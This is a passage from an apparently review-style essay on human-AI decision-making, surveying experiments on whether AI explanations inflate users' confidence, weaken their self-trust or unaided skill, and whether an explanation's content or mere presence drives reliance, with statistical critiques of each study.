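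People who are able to check an answer may not have the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians were too busy to work through explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been validated in clinical use.

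## Whether explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

The three views lead to different predictions about how confident people will be in their decisions. If explanations mainly persuade, they should make people surer of their answers whether or not the answers improve. If explanations add little to the advice, neither confidence nor accuracy should change much. If they help people check the advice, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. Average confidence might then stay the same, even though people had become better at knowing when they were right.

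To show that explanations make users overconfident, a study has to find that confidence rises more than accuracy, and that the explanation causes this rather than the advice that comes with it.

### Surer, but no more accurate

Cohen and colleagues found something like this in their staged puzzle experiment. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the 27 students chose the missing panel from eight options. They earned 10 shekels for every right answer, and the screen listed the system's past accuracy as about 76%.

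The explanations raised average confidence by 0.20 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.010) but left accuracy almost unchanged (p = 0.96). This held whether the system was right or wrong. When it was right, the students were correct in 64.8% of cases before the explanation and 62.0% after it. When it was wrong, they were correct in 33.7% of cases both times.

From start to finish, though, accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points and confidence by only 0.15 of a point on the rating scale. The students may have been slow to gain confidence in answers that the system had already improved. Because the confidence ratings aren't percentages, we can't tell from the experiment whether the students ended up more overconfident than they began.

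Seeing each puzzle a third time could by itself account for the whole 0.20-point rise in confidence. The second look had not raised the students' confidence, which counts against this idea, but during that look they also saw the system contradict some of their answers. The researchers ended each of the two blocks of puzzles once the system had contradicted a student's first answer four times, and nearly every student reached that limit. Being contradicted may have lowered confidence by as much as a second look raised it. The third look brought no new contradictions to offset the effect of repetition.

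The missing comparison group would look again without an explanation. Each group would need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 points, assuming people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6.

### Clinicians looking at the same scans three times

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used similar stages with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They normally do this by measuring the head, so judging by eye was new to them. Each clinician went through 65 images three times, at least a day apart: first alone, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of earlier images that resembled parts of the new one.

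The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement was not significant. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.18 to 3.33 with the estimate and to 3.39 with the explanation added. Unlike the students, the clinicians gained more confidence from the estimate than from the explanation.

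The paper reports both rises as significant (p far below 0.001 for the first, p = 0.014 for the second). With ten people, this kind of test can't produce a p-value below about 0.002, so the researchers must have counted the ratings for each image separately, as if they came from different people. One clinician's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the evidence for the 0.06-point rise is weaker than it looks.

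The average also conceals a difference between two groups of clinicians. Those who said the explanations had helped them gave more 2s and 4s at the last stage and fewer 3s, while the others mostly gave 3s. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the first group was using the explanations to calibrate its confidence, and that the second may have become more confident only because it was doing the task for the third time. The first suggestion fits the checking view. But more spread-out ratings are better calibrated only if the higher ratings go to the better estimates, and the researchers compared the spread of the ratings without comparing the ratings with the errors.

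Some indirect support comes from the finding that the more helpful clinicians found the explanations, the more their error tended to fall (a correlation of −0.74). But there were ten clinicians, and they judged the explanations after using them. Individual results ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

The clinicians' trust in the algorithm did not rise with their confidence. After they saw explanations, their agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Greater trust in the system was therefore probably not what made them more confident in their estimates.

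### Explanations with the evidence beside them

Explanations did not raise confidence in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, which the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims with a system's verdict of true or false. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence.

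Average confidence was 5.70 out of 7 with explanations of the verdict, 5.78 with explanations of the certainty and 5.78 with neither (p = 0.65). Decisions did not differ significantly between the groups either. People who read explanations of the verdict followed right verdicts 76.1% of the time and wrong ones 39.5% of the time, against 72.8% and 35.5% for people with no explanation. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

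The groups may have reached these equal averages in different ways. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. People with explanations read less of the evidence but felt just as sure. That could be a sensible way to save time, since their decisions were not clearly worse, but it also means that some of them relied on the system's account of evidence that others had looked at themselves.

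It is hard to tell from this result whether people were overconfident, because someone who chooses to do more research can be very confident in that choice while having no idea whether the claim is true.

### More words, more confidence

In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants rated the probability that a language model's answer was right. These ratings measure confidence in the system's answer rather than in one's own decision, but the two are closely related when people can't answer the question themselves, as most of these participants could not. The questions were trivia and multiple-choice exam questions, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all far weaker than the models of 2026.

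One experiment with 179 people varied the wording and length of the model's answers. Each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some answers stopped there, after about nine words. Others added a short reason (24 to 34 words in total, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). Comparing answers that had no reason with those that had a short one isolates the effect of adding an explanation.

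People rated answers with a short reason as more likely to be right than answers with no reason, and answers with a long reason as more likely still. The data were more than 100 times as likely if the first difference was real as if it was not, and 25 times as likely for the second.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that people rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.57 for answers with no explanation and 0.54 for answers with a long one, and the data favoured no difference between the two. Both scores were low partly because the researchers had attached "sure" and "not sure" to answers regardless of how likely the model was to be right.

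A longer explanation made people more confident in the same answer but no better at judging it. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. This is the best evidence that explanations can raise confidence for no good reason, because different people saw the same questions with and without an explanation, and no one had to look at a question again.

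To measure calibration, the researchers used a score that catches errors in both directions. They sorted the ratings into bands and compared the average rating in each band with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of ratings in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 20 answers and 50% sure of 20 others, and 14 answers in each set are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so subtracting accuracy from confidence shows no overconfidence. The calibration error is 20 points, because confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points in each band.

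The researchers also recorded the internal probability each model assigned to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. The table shows the calibration errors in percentage points.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People reading explanations worded to match the model's probability | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |

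On the exam questions, most of the error in the second row came from people overestimating how often the models were right. This was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment but 85% of a larger sample, so it was reasonable to expect it to do well on trivia. But the selection can't be the whole reason, because it hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (50% against 51%), and people were badly calibrated about PaLM 2 as well.

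For the third row, the researchers reused the experiment with varied wording, keeping only the ratings where "sure" or "not sure" matched the model's own probability. They chose the cut-off points that gave the best results, which slightly overstates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, the average error over all possible cut-offs was 20.3 points, still lower than with ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's probability improved calibration, but it did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. People could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to give a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

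### Reading in more than an explanation contains

People can also become overconfident by misreading an accurate explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a prediction that someone was at high or low risk of a chronic disease. They used models simple enough to be certain that every explanation was faithful.

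The first explanation was a bar chart of how much each factor, such as glucose or body mass index, mattered to the model overall. The second was a map of how the prediction changed as two factors varied. The third listed the smallest changes that would have changed the result, and the fourth showed the whole model as a formula or a decision tree. Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

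For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true or false, but not enough for the other. For instance, the bar chart showed which factor mattered most, but not whether raising it would raise or lower the predicted risk.

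When the explanation gave enough information to tell whether a statement was true, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the list of changes and 50% with the whole model. For all four kinds of explanation, people who judged such a statement correctly were more confident than those who did not. Xuan and colleagues call this well calibrated, which is fair if they mean that confidence rose with accuracy. But average confidence was 72% and average accuracy was 64%, so participants were overconfident by about eight points.

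People did much worse on statements that went beyond the explanation. Their average confidence fell only to 67%, but their accuracy was 39% with the list of changes and lower with the other three explanations, so they were overconfident by at least 28 points. People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who saw that the explanation didn't give enough information to tell. This difference was significant for the bar chart and the whole model but not for the other two explanations, so it doesn't hold for explanations in general.

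Participants found the bar chart and the map easiest to understand, but these were also among the explanations they most often read too much into. This is awkward for designers, who usually try to make explanations as easy as possible.

Two features of the questions may have exaggerated the effect. One statement was that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk of diabetes, which a person could easily call true from general knowledge without having misread the chart. People may also have chosen "impossible to infer" when they were unsure, and so reported low confidence in that answer. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it shows where people were overconfident but not how much of that overconfidence the explanations caused.

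### The illusion of explanatory depth

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they think they understand how something works better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described this illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these things work, and gave lower ratings when they rated their understanding again. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

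The effect has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Failing to explain one thing seems to make people doubt their understanding in general.

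*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a user who can read a bar chart of the factors behind a prediction may mistake that for understanding the model.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like display based on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. They used these explanations to form ideas about how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less when the researchers examined their understanding.

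This is compatible with Koehler's review, in which explaining something made people more confident, because the two effects concern different beliefs. People who explain why a mole might be malignant come to think malignancy more likely, whereas trying to explain how the software recognises malignant moles shows them how little they know about the software. Asking users to put a system's reasoning into their own words might therefore reduce their overconfidence about how well they understand the system if they explain how it works, but increase their overconfidence in its answer if they explain why that answer is right.

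People can also have the illusion without being given an explanation, as they do about zips. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that AI may strengthen the illusion, because people feel that they know whatever they can easily look up.

### How large the gap is

Three of the experiments measured people's confidence in their own decisions with and without explanations. The experiments used different scales, so the table also gives each change as a share of the scale's range.

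| | Change in confidence with an explanation | Share of the scale | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | +0.20 on a 1–5 scale | +5% | 1 point less accurate (not significant) |
| Nicolson and colleagues | +0.06 on a 1–5 scale | +1.5% | Error 1.4 days smaller (not significant) |
| *Show me the evidence*, verdict explained | −0.08 on a 1–7 scale | −1.3% | Right and wrong verdicts both used 3 to 4 points more (not significant) |
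| *Show me the evidence*, certainty explained | 0.00 on a 1–7 scale | 0% | Right and wrong verdicts both used 1 to 3 points less (not significant) |

The largest of these changes is a twentieth of the scale, and it comes from one of the two experiments in which people were also seeing the material for a third time. If explanations make people overconfident in their decisions, the average effect in these settings is small. Steyvers and Xuan found far larger gaps, of 25 points or more, but these measure how wrong people were while reading explanations, and nobody knows how much smaller the gaps would have been without them.

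Confidence seems most likely to rise more than accuracy when people can't judge the answer themselves and have a fluent explanation to rely on, as with the exam questions. This also happens when they draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. Confidence did not rise when people had the evidence in front of them and mostly read it.

Explanations can also improve accuracy so much that only a large rise in confidence would exceed the gain. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students in four equal groups answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six right. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, better than the model's own 60%. They accepted more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against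 27.5%).

Cohen and colleagues think written reasons may suit verbal problems better than visual ones, though the two experiments also used different models. They asked the students about understanding, clarity and trust but not about confidence, so we can't tell whether confidence rose as much as accuracy in the experiment with the largest accuracy gain. Even students in the group that did best left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected, and a convincing explanation could have made them very sure of those wrong answers.

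## Whether people come to trust their own judgement less

People who become surer of a decision after reading an explanation may trust the system more and themselves less. Researchers have looked for this loss of self-trust by checking whether people give up right answers when the system contradicts them, rate their own ability lower, or do worse when they later work without the system.

People can abandon a right answer, lose a skill, or come to trust their own judgement less, and any one of these can happen without the others. A trainee radiographer might drop a right answer because a highlighted shadow worried her, yet think no less of her skills. A bookkeeper who has let software handle the difficult entries for ten years might have lost the skill without noticing. He would do badly without the software, but he would trust his own judgement too much.

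Experiments that compare advice with and without explanations have mostly measured whether people give up right answers. Research on how people rate themselves has mostly used advice without explanations. Research on later performance has mostly compared people who had AI help with people who had none.

### Giving up a right answer

Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists kept 85.6% of their right answers when given wrong advice, and accepted only about 10% of useful corrections. The advice was a mark on a slider between benign and malignant, with no explanation, so the study shows how firmly doctors hold to their own view when advice is unexplained, but not whether an explanation would have changed it.

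That firmness limited their accuracy, which rose by only one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, although the system was right on 79% of the images and the researchers had told them its accuracy. More experienced doctors followed the advice less, but their own answers were not significantly more accurate. Küper and colleagues suggest that explanations might make experienced doctors more willing to reconsider, but they did not test this.

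The doctors also gave up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice, but only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice. The scoring may partly explain this odd result. The middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a doctor who started with the right answer could lose it by moving to the middle, while one who started at the wrong end had to move past the middle to count as corrected.

Experiments with different explanations have had mixed results. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people kept about the same share of their right answers with coloured words as without them. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also found no significant difference from highlighting the passages of a logic question that most influenced a model's answer. But in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people who saw examples similar to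 the case they were judging kept fewer right answers than people who saw no explanation. Some kinds of explanation may therefore make people more likely to give up a right answer, but there is no sign that all kinds do.

People don't necessarily feel confident when they change their answer to follow advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants made their own judgement before seeing advice. Those who rightly rejected wrong advice were more confident than those who made mistakes, but those who rightly changed their answer after seeing the advice were not.

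### Self-confidence that follows the results

Giving up one answer is weak evidence of how people see their own ability in general. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured people's self-confidence repeatedly as they solved 30 chess puzzles. They describe the procedure in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022). For each puzzle, the 100 participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, chose a final move and learned how good it was. Then they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for half the group and rose from 20% to 80% for the others.

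People's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. When the AI gave poor suggestions, people often blamed themselves and kept relying on it. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Poor suggestions lead to more bad final moves. The bad results lower the player's self-confidence, which makes the player more likely to accept the next suggestion.

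The feedback covered only the final move, which probably made this loop harder to escape. A player who gave up a good move for a bad suggestion learned that the result was bad, but not that their first choice had been better.

Chong and colleagues varied the quality of the AI's advice but showed no explanations. An explanation could plausibly have led players to blame the AI, by showing that a suggestion was bad, or given them even more reason to blame themselves, by making the suggestion look well reasoned.

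Self-confidence may also fall before anything has gone wrong. PsyPost's *Believing you’re working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people did a perceptual task with a partner they believed was either another person or a machine trained to perform as well as a person. Believing it was a machine made them less confident, even when they were right.

### Self-confidence that follows the system's

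Li and colleagues' own experiment suggests that working with a confident system can have the opposite effect. They asked 270 people in the US to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, from facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, rating their confidence in each of their own answers from 51% to 100%. The AI was right 80% of the time, compared with 64% for participants working alone, and its average stated confidence was 80.4%.

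While people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved towards 80%. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. When they went back to working alone, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched.

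For most participants, moving towards 80% meant becoming more confident in their own judgement. In the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were less confident than the AI but more confident than their own accuracy justified. Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy. At the start, more confident people were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but in the two later stages the correlation was close to zero.

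The confidence people took from the AI may have made them less willing to take its advice. Among people the AI advised, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well rejected more of its good advice and accepted less of its bad advice.

Learning the right answer after each prediction weakened the effect. With this feedback, people's confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's once they went back to working alone, probably because they could see how often they were wrong.

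The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions alone, and no group that worked with a less confident AI. People might have grown more confident just from practice, which would also have brought most of them closer to 80%. Li and colleagues reply that accuracy did not improve and that some very confident people became less so. But some of the highest scores fall by chance when researchers measure anything twice. An AI with a stated certainty of 60% would have been a better test, because it should have lowered most people's confidence.

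Everyone in the collaboration stage saw the AI's certainty but not its reasons. Even if a stated certainty counts as an explanation, the researchers didn't compare people who saw it with people who didn't.

### People who overrate themselves

He et al. did vary explanations. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, with a shorter set in between. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

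The table shows the results for the first set.

| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Useful corrections accepted | Right answers kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 27% | 45% |

As He and colleagues had predicted, people who overrated themselves relied too little on the AI system. They accepted fewer than half as many useful corrections as people who rated themselves accurately, and their final answers were much worse.

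The way the researchers grouped people could produce part of this pattern by itself. They classed people as overestimating themselves if their estimate was higher than their score, and a low score made this more likely. Because the AI was right two-thirds of the time, people who ignored it tended to score badly. Some people may therefore have been classed as overestimating themselves because they ignored good advice, whatever they had thought of their own ability beforehand.

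About half of the participants saw explanations, which highlighted the passages that had mattered most to the model. Among people who overrated themselves, those who saw the highlights were no more willing to accept good advice, and no more accurate, than those who didn't. Only 28% of the people who saw the highlights rated them clearly helpful, which may be why they had so little effect.

Half of the participants also received a tutorial that showed them the right answers to the middle set of questions and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. They then estimated their scores more accurately. But among people who had underrated themselves, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that these people discovered they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because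 this group had done unusually well on just six questions and few of them would do as well on the next six.

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, avoided this problem by asking people about themselves beforehand. Their 529 participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly split a restaurant bill. Ordering lobster earns more in any single round, but everyone does better over time if everyone orders hot dogs. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended one or the other. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of its predicted points for each dish.

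Participants who said before playing that they were more familiar with games of this kind scored lower on a test of the rules, so claimed familiarity was a reasonable sign of overconfidence. These participants reported more trust in the Dining Guru than other participants did, but followed its advice less. Schaffer and colleagues think they may have considered the advice good but their own judgement better, or may have reported trust only out of politeness.

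The chart had no overall effect on how often people followed the advice. It raised the rate from about 30% to about 40% among the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity with the game, but made no significant difference among the other three quarters. The explanations seem to have persuaded only people who already doubted that they knew the game. Following the advice more often probably helped them, because the Dining Guru chose the better dish between 60% and 78% of the time, depending on how much error the researchers had added, while participants chose it 59% of the time.

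By contrast, the chart did not lead people who claimed the most familiarity to follow the advice more often, but it left them with a poorer grasp of what the other diners were doing. They may have given the chart attention that would otherwise have gone to the game.

This experiment shows that self-confidence affects how people respond to an explanation. It can't show whether explanations affect self-confidence, because the researchers didn't ask about familiarity again after the game.

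### Whether explanations change how capable people feel

In a direct test of the 2016 warning, people would rate their unaided ability before and after using a system, with some seeing only its advice and others also seeing its reasons. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest result. Participants chose the best exercise for fictional people with different goals and fitness levels. One group saw the AI's choice straight away, with an explanation of why it was better than the exercise a layperson would probably pick. Another group chose first, then read why the AI's choice was better than their own.

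The people who had chosen first felt less competent at the end, although the two groups had learned about equally well. Repeatedly being told why they were wrong could well have had that effect. But both groups read explanations, so the difference may come from being contradicted and have little to do with the explanations themselves.

Explanations might also help people judge themselves more accurately. Koch's review of how AI affects self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), describes a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues. In that study, explanations improved people's sense of what they did and didn't know when they made clear how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own. On this evidence, an explanation could lower someone's self-confidence to a more accurate level.

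Koch also describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with almost 700 participants in total, on logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, people who had help from a language model scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Because they were rating work they had done with help, they may have taken credit for the model's ability. This doesn't seem to show a general loss of faith in themselves.

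### Working without the system later

In the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also measured how well people judged cases after the AI was removed. The 628 participants judged five cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. One group had no AI, and one saw ordinary explanations, which gave only the reasons for the AI's choice. The other three groups saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with another exercise. For example, an explanation for someone who wants to lose weight might say that running is better for the heart and lungs than pilates.

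| Help during the middle 14 cases | Right answers afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a layperson's likely choice | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% |

These figures are adjusted for how well people did on the first five cases. Explained advice did not make people's later judgement worse in this experiment. The seven-point gain from ordinary explanations over no AI was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. People given explanations that drew a contrast with a layperson's likely choice did significantly better than those given ordinary explanations or no AI.

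No group received advice alone, so the gains over no AI may come from seeing the AI's choices rather than from reading its reasons. The researchers also removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but apparently not from the group without it, which would make AI help look better than it was. The last five cases came straight after the other 14, which is too soon to tell whether a skill fades. Buçinca and colleagues cite a firm whose accountants had for years used software to manage fixed assets. Their loss of skill became obvious only when the firm stopped using the software.

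*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, on arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who used an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

Giving up on a problem is a better sign of lost self-trust than getting it wrong, because someone who no longer believes they can solve it has little reason to keep trying. But a person who has just been given quick answers may also give up because they find unaided work tedious, even if they don't doubt that they could do it.

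AI help probably does harm when it replaces practice and does some good when it supplies knowledge that people lack, which may help explain why the two sets of results differ. In the arithmetic experiments, people without AI were practising a skill that most adults have, while those with AI could let it do the arithmetic. The people without AI in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were guessing at a subject they knew little about, with no adviser to learn from.

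Studies of students fit this distinction fairly well. Koch reports a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 school students. Students who used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice but 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. A version that made students set out their reasoning before it revealed an answer largely avoided this loss. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) also reports that programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI's help scored lower on a later quiz, while physics students with a purpose-built AI tutor did better on a test than students in an active class.

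None of these experiments separates explanations from answers. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) compared the two in conversations between people and an AI about puzzle-like games, in two studies with 250 people in total. People tended to do better later on their own when the AI had explained the current state of the game, and worse when it had given them the next move. This is only a correlation, since people who already understood the game may have asked for explanations, and people who were lost may have asked what to do next.

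Learning from explanations is also risky because they may be wrong. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 people and found that they picked up faulty reasoning from wrong explanations, even when the accompanying advice was right. This harmed their work after they had stopped collaborating with the AI.

Little is known about longer periods. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study in which conversations with an AI helped people judge factual claims while it was available, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder or the participants were more bored.

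### When deferring is the better choice

People who trust their own judgement less are making a mistake only if they rate it below what it is worth compared with the system's. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $h$ and a system does so with probability $s$, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

$$\frac{s(1-h)}{s(1-h)+h(1-s)},$$

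which is more than one half whenever $s$ is greater than $h$. With the dermatologists' accuracy of 64% and the system's of 79%, the formula gives 68%.

The real figure was close to that. In 1,953 cases, either the doctor or the system was right at first, but not both. The system was right in 1,384 of these cases (71%), yet the doctors abandoned their first answers in only 221 of them. A doctor with no other information would have done better to accept the system's answer every time. These doctors trusted their own judgement too much, and an explanation that made them doubt it would have helped their patients.

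The gap in accuracy can be far wider. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the company's study in *Science*, which compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

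If the system's and the physicians' mistakes on the hard cases were unrelated, the system alone would be right in about 53% of those cases and the physician alone in about 6%. Even if the physicians had been right in every case the system missed, the system alone would have been right in 64% and the physician alone in 17%. A generalist who deferred to the system on such a case would be recognising the limits of their own judgement.

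But an average doesn't hold in every case. A physician may have noticed something about a patient that isn't in the system's data, and then has good reason to stick with their own judgement. Users also can't always tell how good a system is. The clinician who told Bussone and colleagues that "this thing knows more than me" was deferring to a tool that was wrong half the time.

Deferring to the system also introduces some errors, even when it is the better choice overall. Among 1,000 of the hard cases, the system would be wrong in 170. If its mistakes were unrelated to the physicians' mistakes, the physicians would have been right in about 61 of those 170, and a physician who always deferred would get all 61 wrong. The same physician would avoid far more errors in the roughly 530 cases where only the system was right, but those benefits would go to different patients.

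The harm also depends on whether physicians keep their skills. If years of deferring lowered their unaided accuracy from 36% to 25%, they could catch only about 43 of the 170 mistakes. This would matter little unless the system got worse, as can happen when a hospital changes how it records test results, because somebody would then have to notice. In Chong and colleagues' chess study, the AI's accuracy suddenly fell from 80% to 20%, and players often took the bad results as a sign of their own weakness.

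## Whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence

The list of facts that impressed some of the clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study contained almost nothing new to them, so perhaps any list would have impressed them. More accurate explanations can protect people from bad advice only if people respond to what an explanation contains, rather than to its mere presence.

### The photocopier experiment

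The idea that any reason will do comes from an experiment on asking for favours. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person. Some people heard no reason, some heard that the experimenter was in a rush, and others heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because everyone uses a photocopier to make copies. The researchers called this last kind of reason "placebic", after the pill with no active ingredient.

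They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large otherwise. The table shows how many people agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Both together | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

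Langer and her colleagues thought people were following a familiar script and agreeing to requests that came with a reason, without taking in what the reason was. They expected people to pay attention to the reason if the favour was larger.

With three groups, the effect of a real reason splits into two parts:

$$\text{real} - \text{none} = \underbrace{(\text{empty} - \text{none})}_{\text{presence}} + \underbrace{(\text{real} - \text{empty})}_{\text{content}}$$

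For small favours, the presence of a reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points, and its content added 1 more. For large favours, presence had no effect and content raised compliance by 18 points. Over all 120 people, each raised compliance by 12.5 points, so even in this experiment half the effect came from the content of the reason.

These figures are shaky because the jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of only five people, from 9 of 15 to 14 of 15 (p = 0.08 in an exact test). Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the overall 12.5-point effect of an empty reason has a standard error of 11 points. The evidence that the effect is limited to small favours is also weak, because the gap between small and large favours is 33 points with a standard error of 19. Gelman found no mention of this limit in a recent business book,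 where readers are told that a meaningless reason persuades as well as a good one.

Attempts to repeat the result have had little success. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also ran studies at photocopiers. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so the content of the reason evidently mattered. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original finding. However, Folkes had changed the conditions and wording, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one in the business book.

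### The diet app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier design to software. In a Munich laboratory, they randomly divided 30 people with a background in IT into three groups of ten. Each person used a diet app on a phone to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least and wanted to avoid it if doing so did not affect the result too much.

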